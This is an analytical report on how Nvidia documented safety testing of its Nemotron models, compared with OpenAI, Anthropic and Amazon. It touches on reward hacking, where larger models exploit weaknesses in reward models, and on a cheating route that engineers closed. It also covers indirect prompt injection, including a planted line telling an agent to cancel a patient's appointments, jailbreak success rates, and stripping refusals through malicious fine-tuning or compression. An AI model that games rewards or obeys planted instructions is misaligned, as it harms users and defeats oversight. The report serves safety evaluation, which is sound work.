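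Nvidia had already signed the White House commitments of September 2023, but these probably didn't require it to publish more about the 340B model, even if their threshold stayed at the level of GPT-4. The model scored lower than a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on both coding benchmarks and two chat benchmarks, and slightly higher on instruction following. Human annotators preferred its answers 28% of the time and GPT-4's 25% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

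### Reading the 340B results for a biological weapon

Someone in 2024 who wanted to know whether the 340B model could help a novice make a biological weapon would have had the Aegis finding and the jailbreak figure to work with.

"Very low" in the Aegis test refers to a share of all responses. Suppose that the test had 1,000 prompts, that 50 of them concerned weapons and that four of those 50 asked about biological agents (all three numbers are invented). A model that gave harmful answers to those four prompts and refused every other dangerous request would score

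4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4%

A model could have an excellent-looking score of 0.4% and still comply with all four requests about biological agents. Another model could refuse those four but explain how to make a gun in response to four other prompts. It would get the same score, with all of its unsafe responses in the same weapons category. The published finding therefore doesn't show how often the 340B model refused questions about biological weapons.

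The jailbreak figure is more useful, although vague. If fewer than 30 in 100 jailbreak attempts failed, refusals were weak protection against anyone who could copy a known jailbreak. This probably applies to biology too, but Nvidia doesn't state what requests the jailbreaks contained, and a model may refuse more reliably on some subjects than on others.

Neither result measures the quality of the answers. The nearest evidence is the Instruct model's score of 78.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. MMLU includes a section on virology, but Nvidia published only the overall score. Nvidia reports no score on WMDP, a benchmark with questions on biosecurity that had been public since March 2024, about three months before the model's release.

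So the reader can reasonably conclude that the model would often have tried to answer a determined user, but not that its answers would have provided any uplift. There was a decent argument that they wouldn't have provided much, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which anyone could already download, scored 77.2% on MMLU and beat the 340B model on both coding benchmarks. If that model was acceptable without safeguards, the 340B model may not have added much. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of relative assessment, and Nvidia had most of the numbers for a first attempt in its own table, but used them to compare products.

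### Llama-Nemotron

The Llama-Nemotron models came next, in sizes of 8B, 49B and 253B. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1* card describes the largest, Ultra, as a derivative of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Nvidia compressed the Meta model and retrained it to recover the lost quality. It then trained Ultra on worked solutions from stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and finished with reinforcement learning on science questions, instruction following and helpfulness.

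*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports scores on mathematics, science questions, programming, instruction following, tool use and chat, plus a test of how well the models judge other models' answers. It reports no safety tests. The tool-use benchmark measures whether a model calls software functions correctly, a skill autonomous agents need, but not whether the model would act autonomously in harmful ways.

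Nvidia's training had a large effect on scientific ability, as the scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond show:

| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the starting point | 43.4 |
| Ultra after training on worked solutions | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 71.5 |
| Ultra as released, with reasoning on | 76.0 |

The gain over Meta's model is 32.6 points. Some of it comes from letting the model reason at length before it answers, since Ultra scores 56.6 with reasoning off. Early versions of the 8B model did badly on chemistry, so the engineers added more chemistry examples and the GPQA score rose. This was ordinary science training, but any tests Meta ran on Llama 3.1 were of a model without these gains, and Nvidia reports no test of its own that covers them.

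The lack of a content-safety result is harder to understand. Nvidia's engineers had warned in the 340B report that training a model to be helpful tends to make it easier to jailbreak. They then did a lot of this training on the 49B Llama-Nemotron model, and its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. They also checked its scores on their other benchmarks, and all but one had improved. They had noticed, too, that reasoning training made the model worse at following instructions, and they added a round of training to fix this. Including a refusal test in the same set of benchmarks would have shown whether refusals had also weakened.

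Nvidia may have scanned the models anyway. The paper credits 15 people under "Evaluations and Safety", including Leon Derczynski and Erick Galinkin, two of the creators of garak, and Shaona Ghosh, the first author of the Aegis paper. It would be a little odd if nobody on that team had run a scan. The credits are fairly good evidence that someone at Nvidia worked on the models' safety, but they don't show which tests the team ran or what it found.

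NVIDIA's sub-cards for Ultra add little. The standard fields in the *Safety & Security* sub-card cover applications, known life-critical uses, licence terms and access to training data. A bias sub-card submitted to Ultra's Hugging Face page, NVIDIA's *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, lists "None" for measures against unwanted bias.

### Nemotron Nano 2

With Nemotron Nano 2, Nvidia went back to pretraining its own model. It trained a 12B base model on 20 trillion tokens and compressed it to make a 9B version. The main evaluation in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compares the finished 12B model with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming, instruction following, tool use, long documents and chat. None of the 11 tests content safety or dangerous capabilities.

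The training data includes about 2,000 safety examples. To make them, Nvidia's engineers took harmful and harmless prompts from four public collections, had DeepSeek-R1 write responses, and used safety classifiers to filter out unsafe ones. One of the collections was the second version of the Aegis dataset, an earlier version of which Nvidia had used to test the 340B model. Training on this data is sensible, but it doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour in the examples. Any later test of Nano 2 with Aegis would have to use prompts that the model hadn't seen.

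The engineers also worked to increase the model's technical knowledge by selecting undergraduate and graduate-level documents in mathematics, chemistry, biology, physics and medicine, and having a Qwen model write questions and answers from them for pretraining. The 12B model scored 64.5 on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as Qwen3-14B, which also had open weights. As with the 340B model, this could begin an argument that Nano 2 added little to what people could already download. The engineers don't make that argument, and GPQA alone wouldn't be enough to support it.

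### Why the reporting shrank

Nvidia's safety reporting went from two pages on tests in June 2024 to a paragraph on training data in August 2025. Its use of safety examples may also have fallen, from about 0.1% of the Llama-Nemotron fine-tuning data to about 0.02% of Nano 2's. These shares are only a rough guide, because the two datasets are organised differently and examples vary in length. A few good examples can also teach a model a lot about when to refuse.

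Meanwhile, useful models became much easier to run. The 340B Instruct model needed at least eight H200 chips, according to its card, while Nvidia designed the 9B version of Nano 2 for a single A10G with 22 GiB of memory. The smaller model was weaker, with its base version scoring 74.5 on MMLU compared with 81.1 for the 340B base model in a separate evaluation, but many more people could run it privately.

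Nvidia may have changed its reporting because it came to treat these papers as descriptions of training methods and expected model cards to cover safety, although the 340B card had given no safety scores. For Llama-Nemotron, it may also have relied on Meta's work. For Nano 2, the engineers could reasonably have judged that a 9B model didn't need uplift trials or expert red-teaming, but this doesn't explain why they left out the content-safety scores. Aegis and garak are largely automated, and Nvidia helps maintain both, so running them again and publishing the results would have taken very little effort.

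## What does Nvidia report for Nemotron 3 and 3.5?

Nvidia used about 135,000 safety examples to fine-tune Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550B model of June 2026, up from about 2,000 for Nemotron Nano 2 ten months earlier. It also built a separate model to teach Ultra to resist a common attack on AI agents. But the 65-page technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, contains no score for any of this work and no result from a CBRN, cyber or autonomy test.

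Ultra is the largest Nemotron model, so Nvidia had more reason to test it than any other. Nvidia separately documents Nano, Super and Nano Omni from the Nemotron 3 generation, and Lightning and Super VL from Nemotron 3.5, so their reports may cover tests that Ultra's omits.

### The scores closest to each danger

Nvidia tested Ultra on 26 benchmarks in five groups: agentic work, reasoning and knowledge, conversation, long documents, and languages. It ran most of the same benchmarks on six other open models, including Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. Some of the benchmarks measure skills that a dangerous-capability test would also measure.

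| Danger | Closest benchmarks | Ultra | Six other open models | Dangerous-capability result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 87.0 | 86.1 to 91.0 | No result found |
| CBRN | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 26.7 | 23.1 to 37.7 | No result found |
| Cyber | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a command line) | 56.4 | 49.2 to 67.2 | No result found |
| Autonomy | SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 71.9 | 69.5 to 74.0 | No result found |
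| Autonomy | GDPval (office work, such as reports and spreadsheets) | 46.7 | 34.6 to 54.7 | No result found |

Nvidia doesn't pair the benchmarks with dangers in this way or draw conclusions from them about what an attacker could do. An intruder needs command-line skills, for example, but a general score for command-line work doesn't show whether a model can break into a defended system.

ProfBench, which tests professional research with web search, includes tasks at the level of a chemistry PhD. Ultra scored 56.0, but that score also covers physics, finance and consulting, and Nvidia doesn't report a separate score for chemistry.

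In its model card, Nvidia calls Ultra "frontier-scale" and recommends it for "high-stakes analytical workloads". The card's benchmark table, which is a small part of the card, repeats the scores above and has no row for safety. Ultra scores within the range of the other open models on all five benchmarks, so it does not meet Nvidia's narrow definition of a frontier model.

That range could be the start of a relative assessment, with Kimi-K2.6 as the reference model because it scores higher on science and command-line work. But a relative assessment requires that someone has tested at least one reference model for dangerous capabilities. If every open-weight developer relies on comparisons with the others' models, nobody may have run the tests.

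The comparison also looks different for the base model, which an attacker might prefer because it has had no safety training. Nvidia's engineers claim that it is significantly more accurate than other public base models, and their scores mostly support this:

| Base model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 50.0 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 43.4 | 69.2 | 78.2 |
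| GLM-4.5 | 34.9 | 65.8 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 34.9 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8 | 63.3 | 61.9 |

Some of the lead on GPQA may come from practice with exam questions. Nvidia generated synthetic questions modelled on the training portions of many public datasets and added them to pretraining. In a trial on a Nemotron base model, this raised the GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9, but raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, by only 1.8 points. A model that had learned much more science would probably have improved on both. Still, Ultra's base model leads by about 10 points on MMLU-Pro and almost 6 on programming, so comparing only the finished models could miss a real difference.

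The engineers ran these capability tests carefully, using the same settings for every finished model and publishing the details so that others could repeat the work. They ran two other benchmarks, PinchBench and ProfBench, only once each, after training had ended, to check that Ultra hadn't merely adapted to the tests they monitored during training. With this setup, they could have added WMDP with little extra effort.

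### Safety training without a safety score

Ultra's safety examples began as a set of about 45,000 that Nvidia had assembled in English for Nemotron 3 Super. The engineers had linked each prompt to a policy for answering it, then generated reasoning and a reply that followed the policy. For Ultra, they translated the set into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. They then translated each example back into English and threw out those that had drifted too far from the original, about 10% to 15% in each language. After sampling, they had

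45,000 in English + 6 × 15,000 in other languages = 135,000 examples

Nvidia lists about 8.8 million fine-tuning examples for mathematics, programming, chip design and terminal use alone, so safety examples make up at most about 1.5% of the total. That is almost certainly a larger share than in Llama-Nemotron or Nano 2. Nvidia doesn't list the subjects of the safety prompts, so readers can't tell how many, if any, concern biological weapons or malware.

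The translated set doesn't cover Korean, Hindi or Brazilian Portuguese, which are among the ten languages the card lists as supported. Ultra may still refuse dangerous requests in those languages, because models often carry behaviour over from one language to another. Nvidia measured Ultra's general knowledge in all ten languages but reports no test of its refusals in all ten.

After fine-tuning, Nvidia trained Ultra with reinforcement learning, in which the model made 16 attempts at each task and received a reward for good ones. Safety was one of 15 kinds of task. Nvidia doesn't describe the safety tasks or explain what earned a reward. The card's summary of the training lists mathematics, code, science, tool use and other subjects, but doesn't mention that both stages included safety.

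Nvidia's report gives Ultra's scores on 11 benchmarks after each main stage of training. Between fine-tuning and the end of training, Ultra rose from 34.5 to 54.0 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and from 4.8 to 78.7 on a test of whether a model avoids making things up when it doesn't know the answer. The report doesn't give refusal scores for each stage, which would have shown whether the safety training worked and whether later training for helpfulness weakened it, a problem Nvidia engineers had described in 2024.

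Nvidia released Ultra at full precision and in a compressed format called NVFP4, which needs less memory. It compared the two on about 20 benchmarks, and the compressed version scored slightly lower on some of them. The score on Terminal-Bench fell from 56.4 to 53.9, and on SWE-bench Verified from 71.9 to 69.7. A comparison of how the two versions respond to harmful requests would also have been useful, but Nvidia published none.

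That comparison matters because, as Microsoft and Nvidia have since warned, compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance intact. Good benchmark scores after compression are therefore no evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. The warning appears in their joint paper on managing the risks of open-weight models, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

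Nvidia may have run dangerous-capability tests without publishing the results. The garak and Aegis specialists credited in the Llama-Nemotron paper also contributed to Ultra.

### The Agentic Safety Teacher

Ultra's final stage of training used more than ten "teacher" models, each trained to be strong in one area, such as software engineering, search or chat. Ultra attempts a task, the teacher for that area scores each token of the attempt, and training moves Ultra towards choices that the teacher rates as more likely. Nvidia calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. One of the teachers in the final round was the Agentic Safety Teacher.

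Its subject is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. For example, a clinic worker might ask an agent to summarise a patient's chart notes, one of which contains a planted line telling the agent to cancel the patient's appointments. The agent should write the summary and ignore the planted line.

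Nvidia built a set of tasks like this for several kinds of business, planting instructions in support tickets, product descriptions, résumés and other documents. The four categories of attack are unauthorised actions, changes to data, denial of service, and data theft. In each task, the user's request requires a tool that reads information, while the planted instruction calls for a different tool that changes something. The attack worked if the log of the agent's actions shows that it used the second tool as instructed.

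To make the attacks harder, Nvidia had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each planted instruction until Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. Super could therefore write injections that worked on Nano, but Nvidia doesn't report how many attempts it needed, so readers can't calculate Nano's failure rate.

An automatic checker scored the results in both training and evaluation. It counts an attack as resisted only if the agent never calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen inputs. The natural summary would be

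resistance rate = attacks resisted ÷ attacks attempted

Nvidia doesn't publish this rate for the teacher or for Ultra.

Ultra's exact resistance rate would matter a great deal. If Ultra resisted 95% of attacks, an attacker who could plant 50 different instructions, each with an independent 5% chance of success, would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. At a resistance rate of 99.9%, the same attacker would succeed about 5% of the time.

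A high rate could also overstate the model's resistance, since attacks that fooled a 31.6B model may be too easy for a 550B one. The checker is objective because it uses logged actions rather than another model's opinion, but it misses some failures. It would pass an agent that called the attacker's tool with slightly different inputs or copied the attacker's false claims into its summary.

It is also unclear how much Ultra learned from this teacher. For other subjects, the engineers calculated how much of the gap between Ultra and the teacher the final stage closed:

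recovery = (Ultra after distillation − Ultra before) ÷ (teacher − Ultra before)

On SWE-bench Verified, Ultra rose from 65.8 to 71.7, closing 88% of the 6.7-point gap to its teacher, which scored 72.5. Across the 11 benchmarks, the share of the gap closed ranged from 17% on Humanity's Last Exam to 173% on Terminal-Bench, where Ultra overtook its teacher. The engineers think the method works best for skills such as deciding when to use a tool. Resisting an injection is largely a decision of that kind, so there is reason to expect that it transfers decently, but the engineers could have tested this by adding an injection benchmark to the table.

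Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the model has dangerous capabilities. The teacher protects an honest user from a third party who tampers with what the agent reads, whereas CBRN and cyber testers worry about cases where the user is the attacker. Someone who downloads Ultra to break into computer systems doesn't need to inject anything, because the model already follows their instructions. The training could help this person a little. Defenders could try to derail an attacking agent by planting instructions on their own systems, and a model that has learned to ignore planted text would be harder to stop this way.

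### Cheating during training

Nvidia doesn't report testing whether Ultra can deceive its developers or undermine their control. The report comes closest to an autonomy finding in its account of how engineers trained the chat and software teachers. That account describes a related problem called reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a reward without doing what its developers wanted.

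In chat training, a second model judges the answers and sets the reward. The engineers write that as models become larger and more capable, they increasingly tend to "exploit weaknesses in the reward model". A judge that can reason reduces the problem, but the engineers say substantial failures remain, so they built a stronger judge from Ultra itself.

In software training, the engineers worried that the model would look up the answer, because each task used a real repository whose later history contained the correct fix. They permanently deleted that history from the agent's copy and blocked commands that could fetch it over the internet, including file downloads from GitHub.

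These were sensible precautions. The first is an observation about behaviour, but Nvidia gives no rate and doesn't describe the exploits. The second doesn't show that Ultra tried to get around the rules, since the engineers may have acted before it could. A count of how often Ultra tried to cheat, with a few examples, would have been useful safety evidence, and Nvidia probably had much of the raw material in its training logs.

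### Model Risk Bench and the list of risks behind it

Nvidia's newest safety project, Model Risk Bench, is a set of tools for testing models in general. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that Nvidia launched it on 1 December 2026. Nvidia developed the suite with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia introduced in July and that moved to the Linux Foundation in September. Anyone can get the suite from GitHub.

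The suite consists of shared risk definitions, tests, and further training aimed at the weaknesses the tests find. A company can then retest the model. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* describes tools that Cisco is contributing for code security, checking tool calls, protecting personal information, tracing where a model came from, and content safety. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on software that monitors a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of harmful intent.

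Nvidia and Microsoft call their definitions the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy. It is probably the list in their joint paper on open-weight models, because IT之家 traces the suite to the companies' earlier research on risk management and model evaluation. The paper sorts risks into five categories and 30 specific types. Help Net Security names the categories but not the types, so its account doesn't show whether they include CBRN, cyber misuse or loss of control. Each could fit under one of the categories, but the category names could also refer to other risks.

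| Danger | Category where it might fit | What else the category could mean |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Content | Hateful, sexual or otherwise disallowed text |
| Cyber misuse | Cybersecurity | Attacks on the model or on the company running it |
| Loss of control | Human and AI interaction | Users trusting a model too much |

The paper's advice suggests that "cybersecurity" there mainly means protecting the company that runs the model. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that someone may have altered a model before a company downloads it, and they recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. This is good advice for a business, but a firm choosing a model for customer service has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a nerve agent. A taxonomy written for such firms could reasonably leave that question out.

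The tests appear to measure refusals. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, has built the taxonomy into its Safety Index, which ranks open-weight and proprietary models. According to Nvidia, the index uses both harmful and legitimate requests, so that teams can check whether stronger safeguards leave a model useful. This is better than counting refusals alone, because a model that refused everything would do badly on the legitimate requests, but the index still tests content safety rather than dangerous capabilities.

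The joint paper says that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once users have the weights. Goodfire's monitoring has the same limit, because it works only if whoever runs the model turns it on.

Infosecurity Magazine gives no Safety Index score for any Nemotron model. A good score would be welcome after two years in which Nvidia published few figures on refusals. It would fill the content-safety gap in Ultra's record but would not change the CBRN, cyber and autonomy rows of the table.

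### Nemotron 4

Model Risk Bench would be an obvious test for Nemotron 4 Super, which Nvidia announced on the same day, but neither Infosecurity Magazine nor IT之家 mentions a plan to publish Nemotron 4's results on the benchmark.

The cyber tests matter more because of another announcement that day, that the security companies ReversingLabs and Veracode had joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of developers that Nvidia formed in March 2026 around open models. CrowdStrike, another security company, was already a member. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Nvidia as saying that the new members will contribute data and expertise to strengthen the "performance on cybersecurity tasks" of American open models. Veracode's founder, Chris Wysopal, described the aim as defensive, saying developers could use Nemotron to prevent flaws while they write code instead of finding them afterwards.

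These skills overlap with an attacker's. A model has to recognise a flaw to stop a programmer from introducing it, and recognising a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. Turning a flaw into a working attack takes further skill, and better defences might outweigh the help to attackers. But if the partnership succeeds, future Nemotron models will be better at security than Ultra, and Ultra's scores will be a poor guide to what they can do. Nvidia could measure the change by removing the refusals from Ultra and a later model, having them attack the same practice networks, and publishing how many each one breaks into.

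## How do frontier labs and other open-model developers report the same tests?

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card in September 2026 that gives a threshold, some evidence and a conclusion for each major danger. Nvidia gave none of these for Nemotron 3 Ultra three months earlier. But Anthropic and OpenAI sell stronger models than Nvidia's, so their reports are a demanding standard. Amazon is a fairer comparison because it is a large technology company outside the leading labs and has published test results for two models behind the frontier.

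Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, the day the model came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. OpenAI revised it several times that month and lists each change at the top.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both use two thresholds, one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI calls them High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

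OpenAI thinks that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially practical knowledge gained by doing the work. Its four tests for the High threshold therefore focus on why experiments fail and how to fix them. It bases the pass mark for each test on human experts' scores.

| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
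| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution.

The last column adjusts for refusals, which can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra's score rises from 38 correct answers (63.3%) to 54 (90%) because OpenAI credited it with 16 questions that it had refused or only partly answered. The pass mark is 48, so Astra would have reached it if it knew the answers to at least 10 of those 16, but the test alone doesn't show whether it knew them. OpenAI published both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the assumption that it did.

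For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four prediction tasks, three of them built on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how single changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that task against a threshold of 0.60, and it missed the thresholds for the other three. OpenAI also ran the three new tasks on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. That version scored slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on one, which is decent evidence that refusals weren't hiding much ability.

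SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra separately. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score the nonprofit has recorded. When Astra's helpful-only version tried to reproduce biological AI models from scientific papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did no better than Sol on a test about human pathogens, and worse on another. These results are consistent with Astra being clearly above the High threshold without having made a large jump in every part of biology.

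Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, based partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical tests, and it shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is one of two configurations of what Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model calls its most capable model. The other, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards and is for general use. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

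This is a relative assessment, and Anthropic had made a similar argument in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk section by noting that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Leading labs also compare new releases with reference models, but they have already tested those models for dangerous capabilities.

### Cyberattacks

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It can also meet the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra is its first model at this level.

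Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had probably read about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different one, and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on it, and found two previously unknown flaws.

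The strongest evidence came from tests that experts watched without helping. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and a goal. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also found new flaws in an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. These agent tasks used real software, so they involve much less guesswork than an exam score.

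Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results are slightly at odds with the Critical rating, but OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra succeed against hardened software, so choosing the more cautious label was reasonable.

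Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card. It saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI used these results to decide who could do what with their models. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI planned to let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work at first. Nvidia can't impose either restriction on weights that people have downloaded, so the main decision a test result could inform for Nemotron is whether to release the model.

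### Autonomy and AI research

When assessing autonomy, both labs mainly ask whether a model could take over AI research. Anthropic considers whether the model could replace its scientists and engineers, and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It found that Opus 5.5 was at most slightly ahead of Mythos 5.1 and far from able to replace its staff. Anthropic says outside testers' findings were consistent with this. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested the model before release.

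OpenAI uses five groups of tasks. In one, Astra had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which was better than Sol but below OpenAI's threshold for High capability. In other tasks, models speed up the training of a small language model or improve an existing one on a single chip. OpenAI says that success on the small training task doesn't show that a model could run training at the frontier.

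Both labs also tested whether their models stay within the limits that users and developers set. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious warning signs in Astra's behaviour as in Sol's. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

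### Amazon's tests of weaker models

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets thresholds for CBRN, cyber and automated AI research. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its interactive instruction enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what public tools allow. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reported how Amazon's most capable model compared with these thresholds. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a newer, lighter model.

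| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | about 0.82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench (correcting laboratory protocols) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The scores are modest but useful to outsiders. VCT appears to be the same virology test that OpenAI ran on Astra, since both companies cite an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. Nova 2.0 Lite beat that average and came just short of the 31% mark at which OpenAI would become concerned. Astra scored nearly twice as high. WMDP, by contrast, hardly separates the models any more. In a separate OpenAI experiment, Astra scored 84.8% on 400 WMDP questions, about what Nova Premier scored on biology a year earlier. The question sets differ, but a company that ran only WMDP would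 learn fairly little about how far its model was from the frontier.

Nova 2.0 Lite's score of 0.49 on ProtocolQA is probably not directly comparable with Astra's 41%. Amazon used multiple-choice questions for Nova Premier and likely for Lite too, while OpenAI rewrote the questions so that the model has to supply the answer itself, which is harder.

Amazon also paid the consultancy Nemesys Insights to test Nova Premier on CBRN. Nemesys selected 120 biology prompts, leaving out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP, and three experts scored each answer. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts said it should definitely refuse. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold.

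Nemesys ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys placed the model below the CBRN threshold overall but found meaningful uplift in planning a radiological attack, and Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Krishna and colleagues give no group sizes or success rates, so the study's precision is hard to judge. If Nemesys split the participants evenly across the four kinds of weapon, and then into groups with and without the model, each group would have about 100 people. With success rates of 30% and 20%, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the study could miss a moderate effect in one domain.

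With guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite solved six of 40 practice hacking challenges (15%), mostly easy ones, compared with three (7.5%) for each of its predecessors. Amazon's testers then tried it on realistic practice networks, first alone, then with added context, and finally with a person helping. They found only marginal improvement.

For AI research, METR examined Nova Premier's attempts at six machine-learning tasks and found that none of its solutions worked well. Amazon also ran 100 simulated projects in which copies of the model worked together. Automated judges flagged 32.2% of the agents' behaviour for review, up from 17.4% for the older Nova Pro, but Amazon's reviewers decided that none of the flagged behaviour crossed the threshold.

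The main weakness of Amazon's testing is that it often measured the model and its safeguards together. In one hacking challenge, Nova Premier planned an attack correctly, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. Krishna and colleagues treat this as a sign of safety, and suggest that alignment training rather than missing knowledge explains some of the other failures. Counting the filters is partly fair for a hosted model, because customers get them too, but it means the low hacking score understates what the model can do. METR found that filters were active in some of the material it reviewed, and advised Amazon to repeat certain tests with them switched off.

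### Testing an open model at its worst

For open-weight models, the relevant question is what a capable attacker could turn the model into after release. OpenAI tried to answer this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

To simulate an attacker, the researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in a coding environment. They kept the model private and compared it with other companies' models and OpenAI's own.

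Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. Gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release the weights.

The argument has two parts, and they aren't equally strong. The comparison with o3 ties the model to a threshold, so it would still mean something if no other open models existed. The comparison with existing open models gives

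added capability = new model after malicious training − best open model already available

A small gain over the previous release means that one release changes little, but small gains add up. If five successive releases each score 4 points above the one before, the last scores 20 points above the starting point.

The estimate also depends on whether OpenAI's researchers trained the model as well as a real attacker would. They had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, which makes the estimate more credible. But nobody can recall the weights if a better training method appears later. The study covered biology and cyber, not autonomy.

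Nvidia could copy this method. It has the chips, and its engineers already know how to train a model for a particular skill and measure the gain, as they did with the teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Where system cards fall short

Labs can change the thresholds they set for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, criticised Anthropic for rewriting its threshold for novel weapons. A model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading human experts, which he calls "a strictly harder threshold to pass". Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 rests partly on the model's limited ability to substitute for such expertise.

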